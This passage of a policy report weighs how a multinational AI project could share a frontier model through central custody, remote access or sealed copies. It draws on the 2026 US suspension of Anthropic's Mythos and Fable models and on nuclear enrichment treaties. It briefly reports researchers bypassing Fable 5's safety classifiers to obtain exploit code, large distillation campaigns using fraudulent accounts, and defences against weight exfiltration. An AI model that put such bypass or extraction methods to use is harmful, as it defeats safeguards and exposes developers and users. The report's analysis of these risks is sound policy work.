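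It also fails when an attacker can do serious harm within the gap, before defenders are ready. The gap may never close if an intruder stays hidden in a careless member's network, because they could copy each new version as soon as the custodian delivered it.

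## Keeping the weights in one place and serving members remotely

Under central custody, all readable weights stay in data centres that one custodian runs, which avoids the added risk of many full copies. Members have only remote access, so they depend on the custodian for each answer and on whichever government can give the custodian orders.

### From request to answer

A ministry sends an encrypted request to the custodian's gateway, a server that checks which account sent it and whether that account has used up its allowance. Classifiers, smaller AI systems, then screen the request for danger. If it passes, it goes to the machines that hold the weights in memory, and the model writes an answer. The classifiers can also check the answer before the custodian sends it back and records the exchange.

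The custodian can therefore trace misuse to an account and close it. It can also fix a fault or install a better model once, for everyone. But its records also reveal members' affairs to it. A government that asks the model to find flaws in its power grid's software gives the custodian both the software and the list of flaws. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). When the EU negotiated access to another Anthropic model, the talks covered how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

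### Grades of remote access

The most basic grade of access is ordinary use with the same safeguards for everyone, as with Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A programmer doing harmless debugging will therefore sometimes get the weaker model.

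Members can also pay for reserved capacity. The custodian sets machines aside for them, or promises to process a certain amount of text per minute, so that a rush of requests from elsewhere doesn't slow them down. Even governments can run short of computing power. In April 2026 the White House opposed a plan to give more organisations access to an Anthropic model, partly because it feared worse service for federal agencies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. In a joint project, a shortage would probably affect small members without reserved capacity first.

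A third grade of access gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with weaker ones, for approved defenders who need to find and test flaws in software. Anthropic started with about 50 organisations, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable at finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders. A short list is easier to police, but it leaves most hospitals and utilities without help.

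Fine-tuning on the custodian's computers is the most extensive form of remote access. A member sends training examples, and the custodian uses them to adapt a version of the model that only this member can use. The changes often fit in a small file that the custodian loads on top of the shared weights. Before switching the new version on, the custodian can repeat its safety tests and catch any accidental weakening of refusals, which a finance ministry working alone might miss. However, the member has to send its data abroad and can't take the adapted model with it if it leaves.

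### Who received Anthropic's Mythos models

The closest thing to a real test of central custody among allies came in 2026, when Anthropic held the weights of its Mythos models and decided who could use them. The models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. There was no treaty, and foreign governments had no vote or share in the company, so the case shows how remote access works without the protections a joint project could add.

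| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Not yet released | Mythos Preview announced for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Not yet released | About 150 more organisations announced, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Released to the public | Mythos 5 released to a small number of partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Mythos 5 off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves Mythos 5 for a list of organisations |
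| 30 June – 1 July | Controls lifted, then public access back | Controls lifted, but foreign partners still waiting |
| 10 September | Public access | EU confirms that its cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's programme for trusted users, Project Glasswing, began with large American firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase and about forty operators of critical infrastructure. The US National Security Agency also had access, and Britain's AISI was an early tester. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The 150 organisations that joined later had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose organisations whose software is so widely used that an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

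The new group included organisations in Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. MacAskill wants those seven countries and Britain to found his project alongside the United States.

The US government influenced the list before it issued any order. In April, the White House opposed a plan to raise the number of organisations from about 50 to 120. Anthropic announced its larger expansion in June only after several weeks of work with partners that included the US government.

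### The EU's five-month wait

No EU body was among the first users. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice. On the last weekend of May, it told the European Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access.

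The American order interrupted those talks less than two weeks later. After Washington lifted it, ENISA waited another ten weeks for access. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5, but said it would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said AISI didn't get 5.1 either. ENISA may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

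The export order lasted 18 days, so it explains only part of the delay. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after releasing it on 3 September. By then the EU had more leverage, because it had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models since 2 August, and the Commission had said it would use this power to get access if needed. Nobody has established whether that pressure influenced Anthropic. For a joint project, the comparison suggests that members should agree on the terms of access before the model exists, while they still have money and chips to bargain with.

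### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before sending or transferring the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes those words from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

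Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested older, weaker models and found that they could do the same. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, but its finding is hard to dismiss because the tests included other companies' models.

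The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence, but for years it had held that using software remotely was not an export. It published opinions saying so in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Neither the earlier opinions nor the lawsuit helped users in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order before arguing against it, as any company facing criminal penalties probably would.

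In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of named American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to have access to Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, so allies were still waiting after the formal restriction had ended.

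### What allied governments said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong for Canada to "just accept this" and not diversify. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a joint French and Indian effort on AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports these reactions and says that France cited the episode when it decided to replace the American data firm Palantir with a domestic supplier. The French domestic intelligence agency chose ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also switched from Palantir to a European firm, according to the German Marshall Fund's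 *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Allied governments didn't retaliate with the technology they control. In late June, while Mythos and Fable were still unavailable to them, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue expected to cover frontier models. The Commission also began drafting a European blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

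These choices count against the idea that chip suppliers can easily force a partner to keep its promises. The suppliers had a clear grievance and a strong position but still preferred to cooperate. They might act differently if a cut-off lasted a year, but a joint project shouldn't rely on that.

### What leaks through the answers

Remote access protects the weights but not the model's answers, which a member can save and use to train another model, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini model.

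Anthropic published the largest count, also in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of drawing about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House's science office formally accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported. All the numbers come from American companies that compete with the accused and favour tighter controls on them. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copying models improved.

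Detection is hard because the traffic can be spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A custodian that looks only for unusually heavy users would miss most of these accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Even a custodian that eventually notices a campaign will have given away some of its newest model's answers by then.

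A joint project would know its users better than a company with millions of customers does, because governments would vouch for them. That would make false accounts harder to open, but a member could still collect answers through its legitimate ones. If 50,000 of a member's civil servants each made 20 requests a day, the member would collect a million answers a day, and in 16 working days it would have as many as the three companies together. The custodian could see the traffic but not what the member later did with the saved answers.

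Smaller allowances would limit the loss but make membership worth less. The treaty therefore needs a rule on whether members may train their own models on the answers. Members with AI companies would want to, because model-written text is among the most useful training data, but the leading state would see this as slowly handing over its lead. A ban would be hard to enforce, so the leading state should assume that members will learn something from any model they use heavily.

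Fear of distillation may have helped cause the June cut-off, in which every ally lost access. Officials reportedly worried that one China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account has only one source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

### Shareholders in enrichment plants without the technology

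Governments have previously shared ownership of a uranium enrichment plant while keeping its technology from some of the owners. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope that fuels reactors. Further enrichment makes material for bombs, so states that have the technology guard the equipment closely and sell the enriched uranium.

France founded Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden in 1973, and the company built a uranium enrichment plant in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10% stake through a joint company with France. The Shah's government lent $1 billion for construction and gained the right to a tenth of the output, but France kept the technology. After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new rulers cancelled the country's nuclear contracts and stopped paying. When they later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver it, although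 Iran kept its indirect shareholding. The two governments argued over the loan until 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion in all.

Eurodif did well on proliferation, since Iran's later enrichment programme used centrifuges rather than the gaseous diffusion used in the French plant. But Eurodif did badly on buy-in, because Iranian officials have often cited it as proof that their country can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium at home, the outcome shared ownership was meant to avoid. Iran's own cancellation makes the case less clear than they suggest, but other governments can still see that a shareholder with no control over the plant got money instead of fuel.

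Russia offered stronger promises at Angarsk in Siberia, where it set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre with Kazakhstan in 2007. Ukraine and Armenia joined later. Each of the three foreign shareholders took 10%, and Russia kept 70%. The foreign shareholders can buy enrichment services and receive a share of the profits, but the agreement gives them no access to the Russian centrifuges.

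Russia also placed 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a reserve at Angarsk under a 2010 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country that loses its supply for political reasons can ask the IAEA to release some of it, and Russia agreed in advance to grant the export licences. The country hosting an AI custodian could make the same commitment, which would remove the legal tool that Lutnick used. The uranium is still on Russian soil, though, so the guarantee depends on Russia keeping its commitment.

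A country can buy several years' worth of nuclear fuel and store it, so if its supply is interrupted it has time to find another. A ministry that uses AI to check software needs new answers every day and can't stockpile them, and its access could end within hours, as it did for Anthropic's customers.

### Belfield's comparison with the Joint Strike Fighter

Belfield argues that the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35, is a better model for a joint AI project than CERN, because CERN's research has no significant military use. The United States leads the programme, and the American firm Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft with subcontractors in allied countries. Allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway shared the cost and fall into three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much money it put in, and affects how much technology it receives, whether it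 can bid for subcontracts and how early it gets its aircraft.

An AI project could copy this by giving members that pay more earlier access, more reserved capacity and a larger share of the contracts, while keeping the weights under American control. Belfield warns that the fighter programme is notorious for running late and over budget. He also gives its initial research and development cost as $400 billion, which is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. This weakens his comparison with the price of a frontier data centre.

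In 2009 the Pentagon said it would not give the F-35's source code to any partner, including Britain, which had contributed $2 billion. American staff would write the software updates and distribute them. The partners accepted this and kept buying, which suggests that allies will join a project on limited terms if the product is good enough and they have no equal alternative. Washington has also removed one partner, Turkey, from the programme. But F-35 buyers have the aircraft on their own runways and could keep flying them for a time if Washington withdrew its support, although they would eventually need American parts and updates. Members of an AI project with only remote access wouldn't have the weights and could lose access immediately, so they should ask for stronger guarantees.

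### Clauses tested against June

In June, allied users had at most a contract with Anthropic. No clause in it could have protected them, because Anthropic couldn't promise to disobey its own government. The clauses below would need to bind the host government through a treaty and, ideally, a change in its domestic law.

A capacity guarantee would promise each member a volume of use at a certain speed, and a fixed share of the machines in a shortage. This would have addressed the concern about computing power that the White House raised in April. It would not have helped in June, because members would have had paid-for machines that they were not allowed to use. The guarantee should also specify which model version members get, since ENISA and AISI got an Anthropic model but not its successor. A promise that members receive each new version within, say, 60 days of the host's own agencies would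 at least give them a deadline to cite if the host were late.

Notice before suspension would have made the most practical difference. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five US senators asked the administration what notice, deadlines and appeals companies would get, and how it would avoid cutting off allied users. A treaty could address these questions by requiring 30 days' notice and written reasons. It would need an exception for emergencies, because warning everyone about a dangerous flaw also warns those who want to exploit it. An emergency suspension could lapse after seven days unless other members agreed to extend it. Without an extension, access in June would have resumed on the 19th, 11 days before Washington restored it.

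The clause could also limit a suspension to the grade of access where the problem arose. The Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the technique gave them nothing new, yet they lost access to Mythos 5 as well. A project that knows which government each account belongs to could suspend only one group of users. Anthropic couldn't do this because it didn't know its users' nationality.

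Placing the custodian's computers in several countries would not by itself have protected members from the June order, because Lutnick's licence requirement applied to every destination and also to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company running the model in the Netherlands would have faced the same penalties as in Virginia. A second host protects against such an order only if a separate organisation under local law runs the site, its staff can keep it going without American colleagues, and the United States has given up its claim to control the weights there. A second host would also protect members against fires, power cuts and the physical seizure of a data centre. Governments can write a supply guarantee into an agreement of this kind, as they did in the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, which let a French company buy into the maker of URENCO's centrifuges.

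Members could also deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with a neutral body, to be unlocked if the service stops. This is the closest an AI project can come to Angarsk's fuel reserve. The rules for unlocking it are difficult to write. A 30-day wait would have kept the deposit locked throughout the controls in June, which lasted 18 days. A seven-day wait would have released the weights permanently, 11 days before the controls ended on their own. Requiring several members to combine pieces of the key would prevent one of them from acting alone, but it wouldn't make it easier to decide when to unlock the weights.

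A deposit would also need servers, code to run the model and trained staff on standby, so that members could use the model on the day of the cut-off. The custodian would have to send every new version before a dispute began, since an order like Lutnick's would forbid it to send anything afterwards. Each deposit is also another place from which the weights could be stolen. If the depositary and the custodian each had a 5% yearly risk of losing a readable copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. Encrypting the deposit and storing the key elsewhere should keep the increase well below that until the members unlock the file.

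## URENCO and ETC: running enrichment plants without access to the centrifuge design

A country can also host centrifuges without learning how they work. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and the French company Orano enrich uranium in their own countries using centrifuges whose design they are not allowed to see. They are better placed than the foreign shareholders of Eurodif and Angarsk, who depended on plants under another government's control, but they still rely on a separate manufacturer for every new machine.

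### Why the design is secret

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need between 3.5% and 5%, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. Enrichment plants turn uranium into a gas and spin it very fast inside tall cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, operators pass it through many of them, connected in chains called cascades. Bombs need uranium enriched to about 90% or more, which the same type of centrifuge can produce if the gas goes through enough stages. A government that can build centrifuges for power stations can therefore also build them for weapons.

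The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge know-how in the 1970s, and secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used it. The governments behind Urenco have since tightened their protection of the design, resulting in the rules described below.

### One manufacturer and two competing operators

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo and founded Urenco the next year. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON share the remaining third. Urenco was the sole owner of its centrifuge technology until 2006.

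The French company Areva, whose enrichment business is now part of Orano, wanted to replace its old diffusion plant. It bought half of Urenco's centrifuge business, which became the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). ETC received three decades of Urenco's know-how and now designs and makes the centrifuges. Urenco and Orano own ETC equally, buy its centrifuges and compete with each other to sell enrichment.

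Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe the resulting plants as "black boxes" because the firms that operate them have no access to the technology inside. To protect competition, the European Commission also required the two owners to withhold commercial data from ETC's managers.

### What the Cardiff treaty gives and withholds

The French purchase needed a new treaty, which the four governments signed in Cardiff in July 2005. Article VII.2 of the *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007) requires each government to ensure that ETC's shareholders do not get classified information "by reason of such shareholding". The rule covers indirect shareholders, so as worded it applies to the British and Dutch governments, which part-own Urenco, even though their security agencies help guard the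 same secrets. People get access only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Citizens of other countries can't see anything graded confidential or above unless all four governments agree.

Article III sets up a committee with one representative from each government. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto. The committee must approve any transfer of ETC's technology outside the four countries, any change in who controls ETC, and the location of ETC's factories. It can also give ETC binding orders.

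In return for doing without the design, the operators are guaranteed a supply of centrifuges. Article II.6 entitles Urenco and Areva to as many as they certify they need for their enrichment business, and Article II.7 forbids ETC to discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. In Article II.5, the governments also promised not to take or support any initiative that would impede ETC's work or the building of the plants. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such promise from the US government when they lost access in June 2026.

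Under Article II.10, if plant staff discover something new about the centrifuges, the governments must help get that knowledge to ETC. The governments also can't support commercial centrifuge research elsewhere unless they have first offered the project to ETC and ETC has declined. Competing operators therefore benefit from each other's discoveries, and the rule stops either one from gradually developing a rival design.

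If classified information goes missing, or there is reasonable suspicion that an unauthorised person has seen it, Article VII.4 requires the national security agency concerned to tell the committee and the other three agencies promptly. The agency must then investigate and report what it has done to prevent a repeat. Only the country where the loss happened can prosecute, although the others may submit evidence. The partners rely on each other to notice and admit leaks, which is a weakness of the arrangement.

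The treaty runs for 30 years from July 2006 and then renews for ten years at a time, unless a government gives a year's notice of leaving. It has no procedure for one government to leave earlier. Under Article XIV.3, the duties on peaceful use, inspections and secrecy stay in force after a withdrawal until the parties have agreed on arrangements to replace them, so leaving does not by itself free a government to publish the design.

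Governments can take disputes to arbitration, but any of them can block this on security grounds. That could keep a dispute about access to secrets from reaching the arbitrators, so the unanimous committee matters more than the arbitration clause.

France's acceptance of these terms is good evidence that a capable state will pay for half of a technology company without seeing its main secret. But France already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment industry, so it gave up little security by not knowing how the centrifuges worked. In an AI project, a member that had no laboratory of its own and feared falling behind would give up more by accepting such terms.

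### Investors who wanted more control

Private investors may be harder to satisfy than governments. In 2013 the British government and the German utilities wanted to sell their shares in Urenco, and the Dutch government was willing to sell too. Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because governments rather than shareholders are responsible for the secrets.

As extra safeguards, the Dutch still wanted the three governments to keep the power to approve new shareholders, take away their voting rights, and dismiss directors who exposed the company to proliferation risks. Potential buyers and officials from the other countries replied that such terms would put buyers off. In 2026 ownership was still divided into the same three thirds.

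The buyers reportedly objected to the governments' reserved powers rather than to their own lack of access to the centrifuge design. MacAskill's plan for an AI project would offer up to 23% of the shares to outside investors, who could raise the same objection.

### Plants in the United States

Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, required the partners to send secret technology to a country outside the group. They started with a one-year agreement, the *Agreement regarding Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990), which let Urenco share the classified information that an American joint venture needed to apply for licences. The information went first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could not lower the material's secrecy grading without European consent.

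The permanent agreement, signed in Washington in 1992, had to deal with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which complicates any import of nuclear technology. The Act defines a category of secret called Restricted Data, which includes information about producing enriched uranium, so measurements taken in New Mexico from a European centrifuge can become American secrets. *Overeenkomst betreffende een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium* (1992), published in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, contains the procedure that lets the Europeans see such data.

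The basic rule is that Urenco may receive only what it already knows. Urenco writes a "technology guide" that describes the data it expects the plant to produce, based on its experience elsewhere, including the most extreme and unusual incidents. The US government must accept the guide. A classification specialist approved by the American regulator then checks the plant's data against the guide before anything goes to Urenco.

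Suppose the guide says that one to five of every thousand centrifuges fail each year, and the American plant records nine failures. The specialist must hold back that figure and pass it to the US government. If officials think it may be new to Urenco, they consult the Europeans without revealing it, and Urenco can try to show that it has seen similar failures before. If it can't, the data stays in the United States. American officials also check a random sample of the transmitted data, usually once a year.

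The governments agreed that access under this procedure doesn't count as the United States communicating Restricted Data, so they didn't need the formal nuclear cooperation agreement that American law would otherwise have required. They also expected new data to appear only rarely. The agreement acknowledges a gap in the procedure, because Urenco's technicians sometimes work at the plant and may see unusual results before the specialist does.

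A further agreement, signed in Paris in 2011, extended the scheme to France and to a plant that Areva planned in the United States. Its text, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), adds that the specialist must be an American citizen.

The Paris agreement also has to stop information passing through ETC between the two competitors, Areva and Urenco. ETC may receive American data that it already knows, but it must withhold any data new to Areva from its French staff, and any data new to Urenco from its British, German and Dutch staff. ETC employees may therefore have different access depending on their nationality.

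The agreement lets the United States pass the technology back only to the parties, and the duties continue after the agreement expires for as long as any of the technology remains under American control. The United States must report any loss of the shared secrets on its territory, but the Europeans need not tell the United States about a loss that involves no American information.

### Who has seen inside

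Hibbs and Rengifo describe a few "gray" areas in the black-box arrangement. Nuclear regulators can't judge whether a plant is safe if they know nothing about its centrifuges, so ETC has given them limited classified information, divided so that each person sees only part of it. People who assemble the centrifuges for installation have also received some classified information. In the United States, a few staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at Urenco's American subsidiary have had access to design information under formal agreements.

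Hibbs and Rengifo considered the protections relatively robust overall. The exceptions suggest that a joint AI project couldn't keep its model entirely secret from everyone except the custodian. Safety inspectors and the engineers who install the model would need to know something about how it works, and the project would have to clear each of them and limit what they could see.

### Limits on what the plants may produce

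The countries that use the technology have accepted different limits on it. Under Article IV.2 of the Cardiff treaty, France must ensure that no plant on its soil uses ETC's technology to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. A stricter rule for plants in the United States limits the technology, the enriched uranium and any data classed as Restricted Data to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes".

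Even that wording left room for argument. Urenco agreed to enrich uranium for the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility that also produces tritium for nuclear warheads in a power reactor. *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey, 2012), a legal memo for a member of Congress, set out two readings of the Washington agreement. On the broad reading, Urenco's uranium must not contribute to a weapon at any stage. On the narrow reading, the limit covers the enriched uranium and any plutonium made from it, but not tritium, because the agreement's definition of special nuclear material excludes it.

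The broad reading could have odd results, such as stopping a power station from using Urenco's uranium because some of its electricity went to a military base. The narrow reading would let the uranium help maintain warheads, which is hard to reconcile with a peaceful purpose. The US Department of Energy avoided the problem by insisting that only American uranium enriched with American technology could fuel tritium production. Garvey couldn't tell whether the department thought the law required this or preferred it as policy.

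### Britain's request of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help restore a supply of "reactor fuel for defence purposes". British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which ended production in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can make it. The request tests the treaties because one partner now wants to use the shared technology for its armed forces.

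The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* concludes that the treaties don't forbid such support. Almelo bars the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but not for submarine fuel. Cardiff's limit on weapons-grade uranium applies to France, not Britain. Urenco's partners would probably refuse to let its commercial plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England, do military work, so the Panel considers a separate plant more practical. Almelo and Cardiff restrict only commercial use of centrifuges outside the partnership, and a plant serving the navy wouldn't be commercial.

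The Panel doesn't discuss Article IX.2 of the Cardiff treaty, but that clause could still cause difficulty. It bars each government from using information it receives under the treaty for anything except the collaboration in ETC, unless the parties agree otherwise. Britain might avoid the problem by buying finished centrifuges and leaving the secret work to ETC, but its engineers could need some protected information to design a military plant.

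Britain also has no right to the machines, because the supply guarantee in Article II.6 covers the businesses of Urenco and Areva, not a separate government plant. The Panel finds no explicit power for the treaty committees to refuse centrifuges to a partner, but it argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could block the sale by telling its representatives in ETC's ownership structure to vote against it. France has the most direct route because Orano owns half of ETC. The Dutch and Germans would have to act through Urenco, which Britain also partly owns and in which the German government itself holds no shares.

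None of them had publicly tried to block the request by August. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that Britain's plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. He added that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, though the Panel is unsure whether anyone wrote this down. According to junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, the Dutch government says the enrichment will take place only at Capenhurst. Laka, a Dutch foundation critical of nuclear power, fears that nobody outside Britain will be able to check how far the uranium is enriched there.

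The German government said that Britain had no plans to use uranium enriched in Germany, according to taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco*. The government didn't say whether Urenco's research arm in Gronau would supply knowledge or services. An opposition member of parliament has asked how the government responded to Britain, and argues that the Treaty of Almelo's unanimity rule gives Germany a veto. The Panel thinks France is very unlikely to object, because its own ETC-equipped plant supplies uranium for French naval reactors.

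The Panel therefore expects the British project to go ahead. It also warns that parliaments and the public might never see a decision taken through ETC's ownership, because it would be an internal company matter. Partners who want a veto over military use should put it in the treaty.

### What carries over to AI

A joint AI project could copy most of ETC's legal structure. The custodian would take ETC's place and develop the model, and members would run it in their own countries without access to the weights or the training methods.

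| Rule for centrifuges | Possible rule for a joint AI project | Added difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares gives no access to secrets | Members that pay get use of the model and votes, but only cleared staff with a need see the methods | AI researchers change jobs often and take methods with them |
| All four governments must approve a transfer to a new country | Founding members can veto a new site for the weights | A copy can cross a border without a shipment |
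| Operators get the centrifuges they need | Members get each new version of the model | A version is useful only if the member also has enough chips |
| Improvements go back to ETC | Members report faults and useful changes to the custodian | Reports may reveal what a ministry was using the model for |
| Governments report lost secrets | Same | A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place |
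| Secrecy duties outlast membership | Same | Old copies of the weights keep working |

The American rules suggest another clause, because a host country's laws may turn the records of a model running in that country into state secrets, even if the model came from elsewhere. Members could agree in advance on a list of ordinary records, such as error rates and hardware failures, that always go back to the custodian. They would also need a quick way to decide whether to share anything outside the list, because an unusual failure could be a safety problem at every other site.

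Centrifuges differ from model weights mainly in that they have to be manufactured. An operator who broke one open could learn a good deal about its design, but would need special materials, precise machine tools and skilled engineers to build thousands more. That would take years and give other governments a chance to notice the purchases. An operator who extracted readable weights from a sealed computer would already have a working model and could copy it as often as they liked. A seal that is good enough for centrifuges may therefore be far too weak for weights.

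The comparison with Urenco and ETC works better for research secrets than for model weights. A member with a copy of the weights would still depend on the custodian for the next model, much as Urenco depends on ETC for new centrifuges. A stolen training method is of little use without chips, just as a stolen centrifuge design is without a factory.

Limits on use would be harder to enforce for model weights than for uranium. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%, but no measurement of the weights would show whether a ministry was using them to repair software or to attack it. As in the tritium dispute, members who agreed to use the model only for peaceful purposes would need to decide whether the limit also covered software the model wrote and other models trained on its answers.

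## Running sealed copies of the model in member countries

A sealed copy runs on a member's own computers, but the member never gets the weights in readable form, much as the French company Orano runs centrifuges whose design it may not see. The custodian delivers the weights encrypted and sends the key to the chips instead of to their owners. This relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent server chips that protects data even during processing. Cloud customers use it to rent computers without having to trust the staff who run them.

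### How a sealed copy starts

The custodian first encrypts the weights with a key made for one member. The file is useless without that key, so the member can store it on ordinary disks.

When the member starts the server, the main processor sets aside an isolated area of memory that the server's operating system and administrators can't read. As software loads into this area, the processor calculates its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor then signs the fingerprint with its own secret key, producing a statement called an attestation, and outsiders can trace the signature to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's B200 AI chips, which produce a signed report of their own.

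The server sends both statements to the custodian's key service, which checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, the service sends the key in a form that only the isolated area can open, and the software there decrypts the weights. The AI chips have to compute on unencrypted data, so the hardware blocks all other access to their memory and encrypts the traffic between chips.

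Ministries send encrypted questions to the sealed copy, and its answers leave through a monitored channel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting the amount and format of outgoing data, and letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request. Under that rule, a hacker who controlled the server couldn't make it send out data unprompted, so someone outside with an account would have to keep sending it requests.

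An attestation describes the software at the moment it was loaded. If a hacker later breaks in through a bug, the fingerprint on record stays the same. The custodian therefore has to keep fixing bugs and remove old versions from the approved list, so members must update before they can get another key.

### What the operator and the custodian can see

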